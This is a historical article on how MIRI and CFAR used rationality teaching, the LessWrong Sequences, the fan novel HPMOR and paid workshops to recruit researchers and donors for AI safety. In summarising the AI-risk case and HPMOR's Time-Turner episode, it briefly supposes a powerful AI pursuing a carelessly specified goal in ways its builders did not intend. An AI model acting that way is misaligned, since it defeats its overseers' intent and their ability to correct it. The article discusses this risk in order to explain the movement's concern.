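# Rationalist fiction and workshops as recruitment for AI safety

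## Why an AI charity began by teaching rationality (2000–2010)

Teaching rationality was one of the ways in which the early AI safety movement looked for people. From about 2010 a small Californian charity called the Singularity Institute, and the circle around it, used a Harry Potter fan novel, workshops for adults and a free summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers to find some who might later work on AI risk: the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. On their face, none of the three was about AI. They taught what this community calls rationality, meaning habits of thought that make beliefs more accurate and decisions more effective. (The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.)

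The community-first strategy behind the fiction and workshops predates both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, developed it in blog posts between 2006 and 2009 in response to years of poor recruiting. The plan was to gather people around rationality and train them in it, then raise AI risk with them.

### A charity short of people

Yudkowsky, who has no doctorate and works outside universities, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins. At first they wanted to build a superhuman AI, and to do it soon. The "Singularity" in the institute's name was the moment when technology produces minds smarter than human ones. The institute's description of itself, reproduced in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), put that moment within "the next few years or decades". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a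 design for such a mind that would be benevolent, or "Friendly".

Real fear of failure came later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that he had once thought the Singularity too smart to go wrong, and that even after he took up Friendliness as a problem, he did not feel in his gut that anyone could fail at it. By May 2010, Anna Salamon, who ran the institute's fellowships, was describing its job as averting human extinction. She wrote in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) that the number of people working on this was "frighteningly small". A year earlier, in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), Yudkowsky had passed on a similar complaint from an acquaintance, who kept telling him that the Raelians, a flying-saucer religion, had tens of thousands of members while "we can't even get a thousand people working on this".

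The institute caused some of the shortage itself. In 2003 Yudkowsky had put up a page for people who wanted to program a "seed AI", one able to improve its own design. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quoted parts of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a limited number of slots for "nongeniuses", treated a doctorate in AI as almost a mark against an applicant, and explained that much of the page was there "for the express purpose of scaring people away". When Salamon invited applications in December 2009, several readers replied that the old page had discouraged or annoyed them, and Yudkowsky conceded that it needed updating. As late as 2017, a machine-learning researcher cited it to Kaufman as the work of a crank.

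Raising money went little better. Yudkowsky recalled emailing an annual appeal to several mailing lists of programmers, science-fiction fans and other technophiles. Within hours, people were posting their reasons for not giving. Others did give, including one who sent $111.11 with a cheerful note, but no donor said so on the lists, so each donor saw only the arguments against giving. Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which clever people show their cleverness by objecting. He wanted to train this audience rather than look for a more docile one, and the training was to include practice in agreeing out loud.

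Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, explained the failure of direct appeals differently in a comment on the discussion thread *MIRI strategy* (2013). He wrote that talking about AI had attracted people with an "interest in future technology", which was the wrong trait to select for. When Yudkowsky presented basic arguments to them, their responses were more or less random. The institute had also tried a four-page pamphlet, which "accomplished nothing". Muehlhauser guessed that a charity digging wells might need 1,000 pamphlets to win five useful supporters, while a charity for AI risk might need 100,000.

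These were guesses by a director defending a policy he had inherited, and one failed pamphlet is weak evidence. One commenter in the thread objected, saying he had persuaded intelligent outsiders to take the risk seriously in under an hour of talking, though he meant only that they began to worry and agreed to read more. Another asked whether a short paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good hadn't been enough to convince Muehlhauser himself. Muehlhauser answered that such people exist but are rare, and much of the case for teaching rationality first depends on how rare they are.

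### The community-first argument

Yudkowsky announced his change of course in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). After years of getting bogged down, he wrote, "I threw up my hands and explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, and here it means that he had turned to a smaller task that he had to finish before the original one. His reasoning has four premises, scattered over several years of his writing.

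The case for AI risk is long and strange. It starts from the claim that minds can be more intelligent than humans, since neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and there is no reason to expect evolution's first try to be the best possible design. The next step is Good's "intelligence explosion", in which an AI smart enough to rewrite itself becomes smarter, and so better at rewriting itself. The third is that intelligence does not determine goals. A very capable mind could want nearly anything, and nothing guarantees that it would want what humans want. It would not correct its goals later, either. Yudkowsky's illustration is Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. So the builders have to get the goals right before they switch the machine on. A listener who rejects any one of these steps may never reach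 the conclusion.

Yudkowsky thought that people reason badly about risks like AI. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his author biography at Cato Unbound, the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) contains two of his papers, one on cognitive biases in judging such risks and one on AI as a global risk. A cognitive bias is a predictable error of thought. One example is scope insensitivity, the failure to care much more about a million deaths than about a thousand. Yudkowsky told an interviewer in 2011 that AI research could not compete with a charity for sick kittens until people knew about such errors.

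At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's own conference, he spoke about the conjunction fallacy, in which adding details to a story makes it more convincing, even though each one makes it less likely to be true. The reporter for The New Atlantis found the example ridiculous because "plausible" and "probable" are different words, and people may well mean "plausible". A more awkward problem is that an argument with many steps is itself a conjunction, so someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories has a reason to distrust the institute's argument about AI.

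*People who learn to reason well will judge the case better.* This assumes that reasoning is a skill that improves with practice, the theme of Yudkowsky's 2006 post "The Martial Art of Rationality". LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* summarizes the post as "Rationality is a technique to be trained". The claim also assumes that the skill matters most where data are missing. According to the post *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help*, people faced with a question that nobody can test tend either to call the subject unscientific or to measure something related instead, as when they rate a charity by its overheads because its impact is hard to see.

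Salamon had another reason for putting rationality first, which concerned safety more than persuasion. When an 18-year-old who had left high school asked her how he could become useful, she put work on rationality at the top of her list. She warned that someone who acts on far-off, abstract conclusions without being able to weigh evidence can easily make things worse.

The weakness of this approach was that, if the teaching was honest, some of the best pupils might understand the institute's case and still reject it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and official adviser to the institute, knew its arguments well. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he rejected the central one, that advanced AI built without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race.

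*Some of the people who accept the case will work on the problem or fund it.* In February 2009 Yudkowsky told his readers that he planned to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them, and that he had to be willing to let the others go. He thought this restraint was practical as well as decent, because a teacher who keeps turning the lesson towards his own cause teaches badly and ends up with nobody to recruit.

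### The Sequences, LessWrong and the visiting fellows

Yudkowsky began the teaching in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He had found formal writing painfully slow and, according to his personal website, wrote much faster on a blog. He posted daily for about two years. The posts build on one another, and readers came to call the ordered series of them the Sequences. They cover probability theory, the psychology of bias, the philosophy of science and a good deal of AI. MIRI published more than 300 of them as an ebook in 2015, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. For Muehlhauser, the great length of this introduction to an argument about AI was part of the appeal, because readers who stayed had shown an interest in thinking better.

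Those posts moved to LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in early 2009, where readers could also write their own. When the site opened, discussion of the Singularity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was banned until the end of April at Yudkowsky's request. LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* records jokes about the ban, including "The Institute that Must Not be Named". Yudkowsky felt that he had written too much about AI in the preceding months, and he feared that a site meant for a general audience would narrow and die. He had also noticed that the thought of one day building the AI made every humbler task seem pointless, including tasks the project needed. A reader objected that nobody can faithfully serve an open purpose while working towards an ulterior one, though Yudkowsky had at least declared his ulterior purpose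 publicly before the site opened. The institute's own recruiting notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009), went up on LessWrong during the ban, with a line exempting the post as urgent.

That notice led to the visiting fellows programme. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco, to work on decision theory, a forecasting website and drafts of academic papers. Salamon opened the programme to applicants all year round with *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). Stays ran from a week to three months, and the institute paid for flights, room and board but gave no stipend. She asked for capable people who aspired to rationality and were already "passionate about reducing existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something as final. By 2010 her list of welcome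 traits included "a tendency to win math competitions". One commenter, who had taught high-school students, doubted that this was wise because he had found that pupils who were good at contests and little else often tackled only the problems they were sure they could solve.

### Three aims, and how to measure success

The institute hoped to get three things from all this, and its members often spoke of them in one breath.

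The charity wanted to recruit researchers, and a handful of exceptional ones would have been enough. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the work required new mathematics and that young people were more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and, he believed, better at inventing mathematics.

The institute also wanted donors, because it relied mainly on gifts from individuals. *MIRI Call for Volunteers* (2010) asked helpers to promote LessWrong and to organise monthly dinner parties "to cultivate new supporters". But people who accepted the danger did not necessarily give. In June 2010 a writer on the blog of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, called the risks from AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at them, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

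Yudkowsky also wanted people in general to reason better, whatever they used it for. He called this "raising the sanity waterline" in *The Craft and the Community* (2009), a series of posts on building rationalist groups. He argued that atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana would benefit too, and that each cause could teach a little rationality and accept that many of the people it taught would end up elsewhere. By this standard, teaching a reader to reason better could count as a success even if that reader never thought about AI again.

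One person could serve more than one aim. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of his 2009 holiday at the Santa Clara house, working on papers and the forecasting site. He later returned to look for a programming job nearby, partly to donate from his salary and partly to keep helping with projects.

A more serious problem with counting recruits is that some of them might have entered the field anyway. Economists and charity evaluators use the term "counterfactual effect" for the difference a programme made compared with what the same people would have done without it. If a summer camp can name ten former pupils who now do research on AI risk, but seven would have entered the field anyway, the camp's counterfactual effect is three researchers. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the camp, so any such figure rests on what people say about their own lives or on a comparison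 with similar people who did not attend.

The visiting fellows show how hard this can be. Salamon chose people who already cared about extinction, and the Swedish developer's chief regret was that he had lurked for so long before getting in touch. The house may have brought him in sooner, or he might have kept lurking without it. Muehlhauser's talk of filters raises the same doubt about the Sequences, which may have picked out people who already thought well without teaching them anything. Picking them out would still have been useful if nobody else was going to tell them about the problem.

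## The Harry Potter novel and its changing purpose (2010–2015)

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a free fan novel set in the world of Harry Potter. Yudkowsky posted it on FanFiction.Net a few chapters at a time, under the pen name Less Wrong. According to its entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, it ran from 28 February 2010 to March 2015 and came to about 660,000 words in 122 chapters. By the summer of 2012, the Singularity Institute regarded it as a recruiting tool. Yudkowsky's purpose in 2010 is harder to establish, because his fullest account dates from after the novel had succeeded.

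### The story and its lessons

In J. K. Rowling's books, Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise him. In HPMOR, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, and eleven-year-old Harry is bookish and arrogant and knows a good deal of physics and psychology. The novel covers only his first year at Hogwarts, the school for wizards, where he is determined to find out how magic works. His cleverest teacher, Professor Quirrell, turns out to be Lord Voldemort, the villain of the original books. In Gretta's interview *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), Yudkowsky described Harry as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", and Quirrell as an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry.

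The novel presents its lessons in reasoning as scenes. On the train to school, Harry gives Hermione Granger a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. The numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and she has to discover it by proposing other triplets and hearing whether they follow it too. She proposes triplets that fit her guess, hears "yes" each time, and announces the wrong rule. The correct rule is any three numbers in increasing order. To discover this, she needed to try a triplet that she expected to break the rule.

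Later Harry has Draco Malfoy test his family's belief that wizards are growing weaker because they marry people of non-magical descent. Harry makes him list rival explanations, such as that wizards have lost knowledge, and work out what each one predicts before they look at any evidence. Draco then asks about the children of couples who come from magical families but have no magic themselves. About a quarter of these children are wizards, which is the fraction expected if magic depends on a single gene and a child needs a copy from both parents. This rules out the family's theory, so Draco can no longer believe what his father taught him, and he attacks Harry with a curse.

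Yudkowsky sometimes asked readers to solve problems in the plot. At one point a court sentences Hermione, whom an enemy has framed for attempted murder, to a prison whose guards destroy the inmates' minds. He stopped there and let readers try to work out how Harry could save her. In *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, from March 2012, he reported that together they had found almost everything except two elements, one of which was that Harry pays a large sum of money. The clue was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on taboo trade-offs, in which people balk at weighing something sacred, such as a life, against cash. Yudkowsky noticed that many readers had overlooked simple solutions in favor of complicated ones because they suspected him of planting false hints. "Your job is to outwit the universe, not the author," he told them. Several readers wrote to him that the puzzle had hurt their exam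 results.

In Chapter 88, Harry learns that Hermione is missing and a troll is loose in the school, and the word "Tick" interrupts the text at seemingly random moments. Yudkowsky explained in July 2013 that each tick follows a thought that, in retrospect, did nothing to solve the emergency. Some readers also practised forecasting on the book. *Methods of Rationality predictions* collects their recorded guesses about the plot from several websites, including how Harry would save Hermione.

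### Echoes of the AI argument

The plot contains no AI, but several episodes closely follow arguments about AI. Early on, Harry gets a Time-Turner, which can take him back up to six hours, and tries to use it to factor a large number. He arranges things so that, he believes, the only consistent history is one in which he receives a slip of paper from the future with the number's two prime factors on it. The slip he receives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in his own shaky handwriting. It frightens him so much that he copies out the same words and sends them back, which makes that history consistent too. The result met his condition in a way he had not thought of, and people who worry about AI expect similar trouble from a powerful machine with a carelessly specified goal.

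Near the end, Harry and Quirrell stand before a magic mirror that, according to its inscription read backwards, shows "your coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky had used that phrase in 2004 to name his proposal that a Friendly AI should aim at roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Voldemort, who has heard prophecies that Harry will bring about the end of the world, makes him swear a magically binding vow not to destroy it. The vow is a crude version of fixing a mind's goals before it becomes too powerful to correct.

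In the novel, an ancient spell called the Interdict of Merlin lets powerful magic pass only from one living mind to another, so nobody can learn it from a book. The institute's staff had a comparable worry about AI. In a February 2011 interview, they told Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, that publishing general insights into how to build it could be dangerous, according to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011).

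A reader could finish the novel without making any of these connections. Readers who already knew Yudkowsky's blog posts would see them more easily, and the story gave other readers a reason to read the posts.

### Why he began it

Yudkowsky's fullest account of his motives is *Hero Licensing* (2017), an invented dialogue that he largely wrote in 2014. In it, his younger self is typing on a laptop in a park in 2010 when Pat Modesto, a fictional sceptic who knows Harry Potter fan fiction well, asks what he is doing. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky in 2014, joins in.

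The younger man says his main project is a nonfiction book on rationality, which is going very slowly. He is writing the story in his off hours to learn whether he has become a slow writer or whether the problem is that one book. He also dislikes how novelists write clever characters, who tend to speak many languages and make foolish choices, and he wants to see it done properly once. He gives a larger reason only when Pat asks how any of this will help save the world: "nonfiction writing conveys facts; fiction writing conveys experiences". He fears that his two years of blogging have not taught enough real skill, and he hopes readers will learn more by experiencing the thoughts of someone trying to be rational. When Pat asks whether he thinks this will eventually matter to saving the world, he replies, "Mm, more or less."

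Finding AI researchers is not among these reasons, but the stranger brings it up when describing the book's success as of early 2014. By then HPMOR had more reviews than any of the over 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.Net. It had also brought at least one gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, to several workshops at MIRI.

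The younger Yudkowsky puts the chance of an outcome at least that good at about 10%, an estimate he reaches by imagining bets. He would happily bet $1 on the story against Pat's $20, and he would start to feel nervous about betting against it at 4 to 1. The geometric mean of 20 and 4 is about 9, so he settles on odds of 9 to 1 against. Pat puts the chance at 0.1% and calls even that generous. Pat reckons that perhaps 5,000 of the 500,000 stories are serious competition, and that a hard-working author might reach the top tenth of those. That gives the author one chance in 500 of being the best, which Pat lowers to one in 1,000 because other sites have better stories.

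Pat then multiplies the chances that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic (80%), writes fast enough (50%), gets the story in his head onto the page (25%) and learns quickly enough to make up for his weaknesses (50%). The product is 5%. Yudkowsky objects that these events are not independent, since an enthusiastic author also writes faster, and that a project can recover when one step fails. Anyone can make the answer as small as they like by adding more steps to such a list.

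That is a fair criticism of Pat's arithmetic, but it doesn't support the 10%. Yudkowsky invented both sides of the argument when he already knew how well the book had done. He concedes that none of Pat's questions had occurred to him in 2010, so the 10% is a number he assigned to his past self four years later. The stranger also admits some doubts about the writing-speed explanation, and teases the younger Yudkowsky for being careful not to reveal what he really hopes the book will do. Yudkowsky may therefore have had a larger ambition that he kept to himself.

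Karnofsky's interview notes from February 2011 were written closer to the time. The institute's staff listed "evangelism" among their main activities, by which they meant getting more people interested and preparing for a team to build Friendly AI. They listed two books on rationality and a conference under Yudkowsky's name, but not the novel, though he had posted more than half of it by then. The omission fits a hobby better than a recruiting campaign. But later in the interview the staff said they were working to prove themselves, so they may have preferred not to mention Harry Potter.

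### The author's notes (2012–2015)

Yudkowsky published notes alongside the chapters and progress reports between them. These included reading tips, thanks for fan art, and news of whatever he and his friends were organising. In early 2012 he was starting a nonprofit with Salamon and Julia Galef, who was well known among scientific sceptics. It became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). He asked readers to apply for jobs there and invited those near San Francisco, preferably people who had not read the Sequences, to test its exercises on Saturday afternoons. He also offered to post a new chapter every two days until he ran out if somebody gave $1.6 million to launch the nonprofit.

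*Author's Notes, Ch. 85* (April 2012) opens with a letter from a parent whose twelve-year-old son used to hate mathematics and now wanted to know about Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. "Speaking of which," Yudkowsky continued, and announced a free summer camp for twenty mathematically talented teenagers, the first SPARC (Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition). He also advertised rationality "minicamps" for adults, the next Singularity Summit and the Sequences.

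A few weeks later, in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser made the recruiting purpose explicit, calling the novel "one of the best tools we have" for finding young mathematicians and programmers. He wrote, without giving figures, that a "surprisingly large proportion" of people in university mathematics and computer science departments were reading it. The institute planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments. Muehlhauser introduced the idea with "perhaps surprisingly", which suggests that the institute had noticed the book's effect on mathematicians and decided to use it.

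In December 2012 Yudkowsky told readers that his employer, the Singularity Institute, had let him work on the novel full-time for a week, and would let him do so until the story was finished if they gave CFAR a total of $1 million. In his note to Chapter 87, posted the same month, he announced that the institute might begin its own AI research if it could find the people. He asked anyone who was "a math supergenius" and wanted to save the world to get in touch, and not to be shy about listing credentials. The institute was also about to drop "Singularity" from its name, mainly to look more credible to mathematicians it might hire. Chapter 87 itself draws on a CFAR workshop unit that the mathematician Andrew Critch had developed.

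In July 2013 Yudkowsky asked readers to help distribute free printed copies to gifted students, an idea that others later took much further. That December, he ended a note with his most direct appeal. In role-playing games, a "PC" is a character whom a player controls, as opposed to a bystander. To be a PC, he wrote, "you've got to involve yourself in the Plot of the Story". He thought that, seen from a hundred million years in the future, the plot was likely to be about the creation of AI or the next great advance in human rationality. He added that important things get done by "whoever actually shows up". Readers had already met this idea in the novel, where Harry tells Hermione that a hero remains responsible for the outcome even after handing a problem to the proper authority.

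In the summer of 2014 an anonymous sponsor and MIRI gave Yudkowsky a month in a remote house in North Carolina to draft the ending. In *Author's Notes, Ch. 102* (2014) he recommended *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book on the dangers of AI, and a conference on effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. He also said he got a warm feeling when he heard of people who had come to effective altruism partly through HPMOR. He returned to recruiting mathematicians in *Author's Note 119* (2015), where he remarked how hard it would be to explain briefly why a Harry Potter story "would be a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" for research on AI safety.

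That remark suggests that he had the plan from the start, but he wrote it at the end, when he knew that a medallist had come. The dated record supports such a plan only from 2012, when the institute and its founder were deliberately using the novel to find mathematicians. From the end of that year, the institute also paid for some of the writing. For 2010, there is good evidence only that he wanted to teach rationality and to enjoy himself. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a novel that taught rationality already served his 2009 plan, whether or not he had olympiad winners in mind.

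Olympiad winners may also have been the wrong people to look for. MIRI set out its strategy in an October 2013 conversation and later published the transcript (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky wanted to leave community growth to CFAR as far as possible and to gather people who would do research. Muehlhauser hoped to attract "literally the smartest people in the world". The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied that people have different skills, and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

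### Readers and meetups

By April 2012 the FanFiction.Net version had 17,417 reviews and about 9.4 million page views. Reading all 85 chapters then online took at least 85 views, so there had been at most about 110,000 complete readings on that site. More people must have opened the book, since many give up on a long story early. Others read it elsewhere, as an ebook or in translation, or listened to a fan-made podcast with a full cast. By the start of 2014 the page views had passed 15 million.

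The novel's Reddit forum is a better guide to how many keen readers it had. The forum had just over 100 subscribers in April 2012, 1,367 by September, when Yudkowsky posted *Progress Report: September 1st* (2012), and 2,400 by December. At the start of 2014 it had 6,000.

Keen readers could easily reach the institute's circle. Yudkowsky's pen name was the name of a website, LessWrong, and in *More Info* on the novel's site, he told anyone who wanted to know everything Harry knows "and then some" to read the Sequences. LessWrong also hosted long discussions of the new chapters, including one on Chapter 84 that drew more than 1,097 comments. The same site gave commenters ready access to posts about AI.

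Yudkowsky posted the last chapter on 14 March 2015. In January, in *Author's Note, Ch. 103* (2015), he had invited readers to meet that day, or else to look for one another at any local celebration of Pi Day (3/14). He also used the note to raise money for CFAR, telling readers that nobody else was making an organised attempt to develop, test and teach the kind of thinking he gave his characters. *Author's Note 116* listed twenty parties, in cities including Phoenix, Brussels, Mumbai and Colombo. Oliver Habryka coordinated them; he later came to lead Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong and now maintains the novel's website.

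These figures don't measure how many readers later attended a workshop, donated or took a job, and the gold medallist is a single case.

### Objections to the book as persuasion

Some of Yudkowsky's friends and readers thought he was wasting his time writing fan fiction, since by his own reckoning he was one of very few people working on the most important problem in the world. One of these doubters, quoted in a wiki entry titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, later wrote that Yudkowsky had proved them "wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before". He cited the novel's hundreds of thousands of readers, and bright students at MIT who publicly credit their advisers for their interest in AI safety but privately admit that it came from the fan fiction.

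The book took less of the institute's time than its length suggests. Yudkowsky wrote the first 365,000 words in nine months while working on other things. He slowed down badly after Chapter 63, and for some of that time his other recruiting work delayed the novel. In July 2012 he had only two days for it because he was preparing workshops and the summer camp.

Other critics doubted that the novel's lessons were any good. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous reviewer su3su2u1 gave it 1.5 stars out of 5, but granted that some of the reworkings of Rowling's plot were clever, such as the Interdict of Merlin, which explains why a wizard would leave a monster under the school to pass on his spells. At the climax, Voldemort's armed followers surround Harry, and Yudkowsky gave readers sixty hours to find him a way out, or the story would have a shorter and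 sadder ending. Harry escapes using a magical skill that nobody else in the story has. A reader commenting on *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* contrasted this with a story in which an ordinary man beats an ancient vampire through a long series of careful preparations. The reader wrote that people can use the lesson of that story in real life, but not the lesson of Harry's escape.

Yudkowsky had a partial answer to the suspicion that an author can make any method win. He promised "I do not lie to my readers", and he held that a character's powers are only believable if the author has prepared the reader for them. This makes the puzzles fair, but it doesn't show that readers who solve them, or watch Harry solve them, reason any better afterwards. In *Hero Licensing*, Pat asks how much skill readers gain from the average story with a rational hero. Yudkowsky replies that he is not writing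 an average story, and mentions the scientists and engineers inspired by Robert Heinlein's science fiction. Their example is evidence that novels can change what people want to do with their lives, which matters more for recruiting than for teaching.

Harry puts many readers off. In June 2012 Yudkowsky called it "a major flaw" that his hero does not lose badly until Chapter 10, and he rewrote an early quarrel that had looked too much like a victory. He also toned down a conversation with Draco because several parents planned to give the book to their children. He explained that he was willing to drive readers away for major reasons but not for minor ones. In 2013 some readers accused him of anti-feminism over "fridging", the practice of harming a female character to give a male hero a motive. He answered at length, but warned that an author who has to explain his text has failed.

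Yudkowsky was most concerned about the damage to the institute's reputation. In March 2015 he wrote that his fiction had been bad as well as good for public relations. He said that something about it attracted a "Sneer mindset" among journalists and on social media, which harmed the projects he worked on. Some admirers agreed, and feared that the story made serious beliefs look ridiculous by association. The institute knew about the medallist who came to its workshops, but it could not tell how many mathematicians had read a few chapters and decided that the people behind them were cranks. Yudkowsky did not think he could write more cautiously without spoiling the fiction and his own pleasure in it. He held back an epilogue he had drafted years earlier, mainly because he expected it to cause more trouble of the same kind.

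## CFAR workshops, from no AI on the timetable to an open AI mission (2012–2020)

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught adults in person. Yudkowsky had used his author's notes to find it staff, volunteers and money. CFAR's *Mission* page lists its founders as Salamon, Galef, Critch and Valentine Smith. MIRI provided CFAR's first funding and shared an office with it in Berkeley, according to the New York Times Magazine article excerpted in Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016). For its first four years CFAR presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it taught skills without favouring any one problem. In December 2016 it announced that it would focus on AI safety, and some of its donors said they would stop giving.

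### What happened at a workshop

In the spring of 2013, Galef's *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* (2013) invited applications for three workshops. Participants paid $3,900 for four days at a retreat near San Francisco, including food and lodging. The first three days each had six hours of classes, in groups of four to six that the instructors kept reshuffling so that everyone met. The fourth day was for working out how to use the material at home, and anyone who skipped it paid $500 less. Staff held one-to-one follow-up sessions for six weeks afterwards. Participants also joined an alumni network, which offered parties, online forums and introductions to potential collaborators from other workshops.

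The price attracted some mockery. SFist (2016), a San Francisco news site, called CFAR's people "charlatan-sounding" and told CFAR's customers to stop paying. But CFAR offered scholarships and full refunds to dissatisfied customers, and it had run the earliest workshops at a loss. According to a later CFAR FAQ, the fee ran from $1,900 to $4,900 depending on income, and it covered the workshop and about half of CFAR's other running costs. By then a workshop lasted four and a half days and took about 25 people. The median age was 25, and there were more than 1,000 alumni.

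Applicants filled in a short form, and staff then interviewed them, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, and asked what they hoped to get out of the workshop. Galef wanted entrepreneurs, teachers, scientists and activists as well as LessWrong readers. But CFAR advertised little, and people tended to hear of it through LessWrong or from colleagues, usually at technology companies, so many came from circles where AI risk was already familiar.

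The classes were about the participants' own lives. In the sample schedule CFAR now publishes, participants spend the first evening listing their "bugs", the problems they would like to fix, and later practise the techniques on them. In one evening exercise, they might ask a stranger for something or sing in public, then compare what happens with what they expected.

CFAR adapted its Murphyjitsu technique from "prehindsight", an exercise that many business leaders recommend. A participant imagines that her plan has already failed and asks what most likely went wrong. She changes the plan to address that problem and mentally rehearses the difficult moment so that she will do the right thing when it comes. Then she imagines the new plan failing, and repeats the process until a failure would surprise her.

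Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI when he attended in March 2013, used it on his sleep, which was good only one or two nights a week. One cause was that he stayed late at the office or at his girlfriend's place and was then too tired to go home, where he had a good mattress. In a follow-up session, Salamon helped him work through how a resolution to go home could fail. He set himself a limit of 12:30 a.m. and told other people to send him home if they saw him out later. He decided to keep a jacket at the office in case the walk was cold. He also roughly calculated that a good night's sleep was worth the taxi fare, and practised calling a taxi in his imagination. Within weeks, he reported sleeping well almost every night. His account is a testimonial, since he knew all the instructors and was writing in praise of the course, but it shows what the technique involves.

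Another class teaches people to find their "cruxes". A crux is a reason for a belief that, if it turned out to be false, would change the person's mind. People asked why they believe something usually list points in its favour, many of which they could give up and still believe it. CFAR has them ask instead what would change their minds. In "double crux", two people who disagree look together for a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, and that would change either person's mind about the original question. Then they discuss that claim. The method suits the case for AI risk, which has several steps. Two people can argue about killer robots for an hour before noticing that they disagree about whether anyone will build a human-level AI this century.

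Galef acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the material in rigorous long-term studies. A sceptic replied that even camps that claim to cure homosexuality have testimonials, and asked how CFAR accounted for the boost people get from any self-help course. A participant from January 2013 answered that most of the value had come from meeting the instructors and other students, and that one five-minute conversation had completely changed their attitude to diet and exercise. This hardly answered the objection, but a workshop could be a good way to find recruits even if the techniques did little, because the staff spent four days living with people they had picked for being analytical and motivated, and kept in touch with them afterwards.

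### Salamon's motive

The 2012 minicamps, held while CFAR was still legally part of the Singularity Institute, included a class or two on AI safety. Salamon recalled this years later, when a LessWrong reader wondered how open CFAR had been about its interest in the subject. After the minicamps, CFAR dropped AI from the official programme. She wrote that how much CFAR told people about the motive varied from year to year.

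AI risk remained a large part of Salamon's reason for doing the work, though she did not think the same was true of Galef and some of the others. It led her to try to keep control of the organisation and influenced whom she admitted. It also affected the curriculum, in which she wanted Bayes' rule because she thought it was necessary, or at least helpful, for following the argument about AI. Another reader disputed this because he had accepted the argument after reading a short story about postage stamps, when he knew nothing about Bayes.

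People who paid for classes in planning and prediction got them, and could attend without hearing a lecture on AI. They may not have known that someone had judged their applications partly with AI in mind.

Salamon's colleagues Galef and Smith joined CFAR in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation, and had built their careers around that version of it. In a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), Salamon admitted that she had "goofed" in how she treated them. She attributed most such failures of integrity to poor planning rather than deviousness, as when someone promises a friend to finish a project by Tuesday and then doesn't. She volunteered both this admission and her later one that she had tried to keep control of the organisation for the sake of AI, but her explanation is hard to reconcile with the later account, because trying to keep control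 takes some planning.

CFAR seems to have been more open with effective altruists. One person who heard its staff speak at an effective altruism conference in 2014 remembered them describing a plan to find and bring together people with some mixture of rationality, altruism and competence, in the hope that they would pick up these qualities from one another. The staff wanted to produce people who would solve the world's big problems, of which AI was only one.

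### Summer fellows and a large grant (2015–2016)

CFAR brought AI back in separate programmes and left its ordinary workshops unchanged. In July 2015 it ran the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which prepared people for technical research on alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals match what humans want. Places were free. The organisers interviewed applicants and looked for mathematical talent and knowledge, but set no formal requirements. They would run the programme only if they found at least 14 good participants.

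The organisers announced the programme for MIRI so late that one reader complained. An organiser replied in 2015 that it was a last-minute idea and that they could not have planned it a year earlier. Since then, the organiser said, AI risk had become more respectable, more mathematicians were interested in it, and a programme for MIRI fitted better with CFAR's brand and its appeal to a wide audience. The reply came before anyone was arguing about CFAR's mission, and it suggests that the staff had kept their distance from AI partly for fear of putting people off.

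The programme became an annual event. In 2018, under the name *AI Summer Fellows Program*, it ran from 27 June to 14 July with 20 to 24 participants. The notice *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019) advertised the fifth programme for 9 to 24 August. Applications were due by the end of March, and the organisers interviewed finalists in the first half of April. Participants went to CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. They took classes in applied rationality, got an overview of how MIRI saw the problem, and spent several days working on open questions with its researchers. The organisers particularly wanted people interested in "embedded agency", MIRI's name for the difficulties that arise when a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about.

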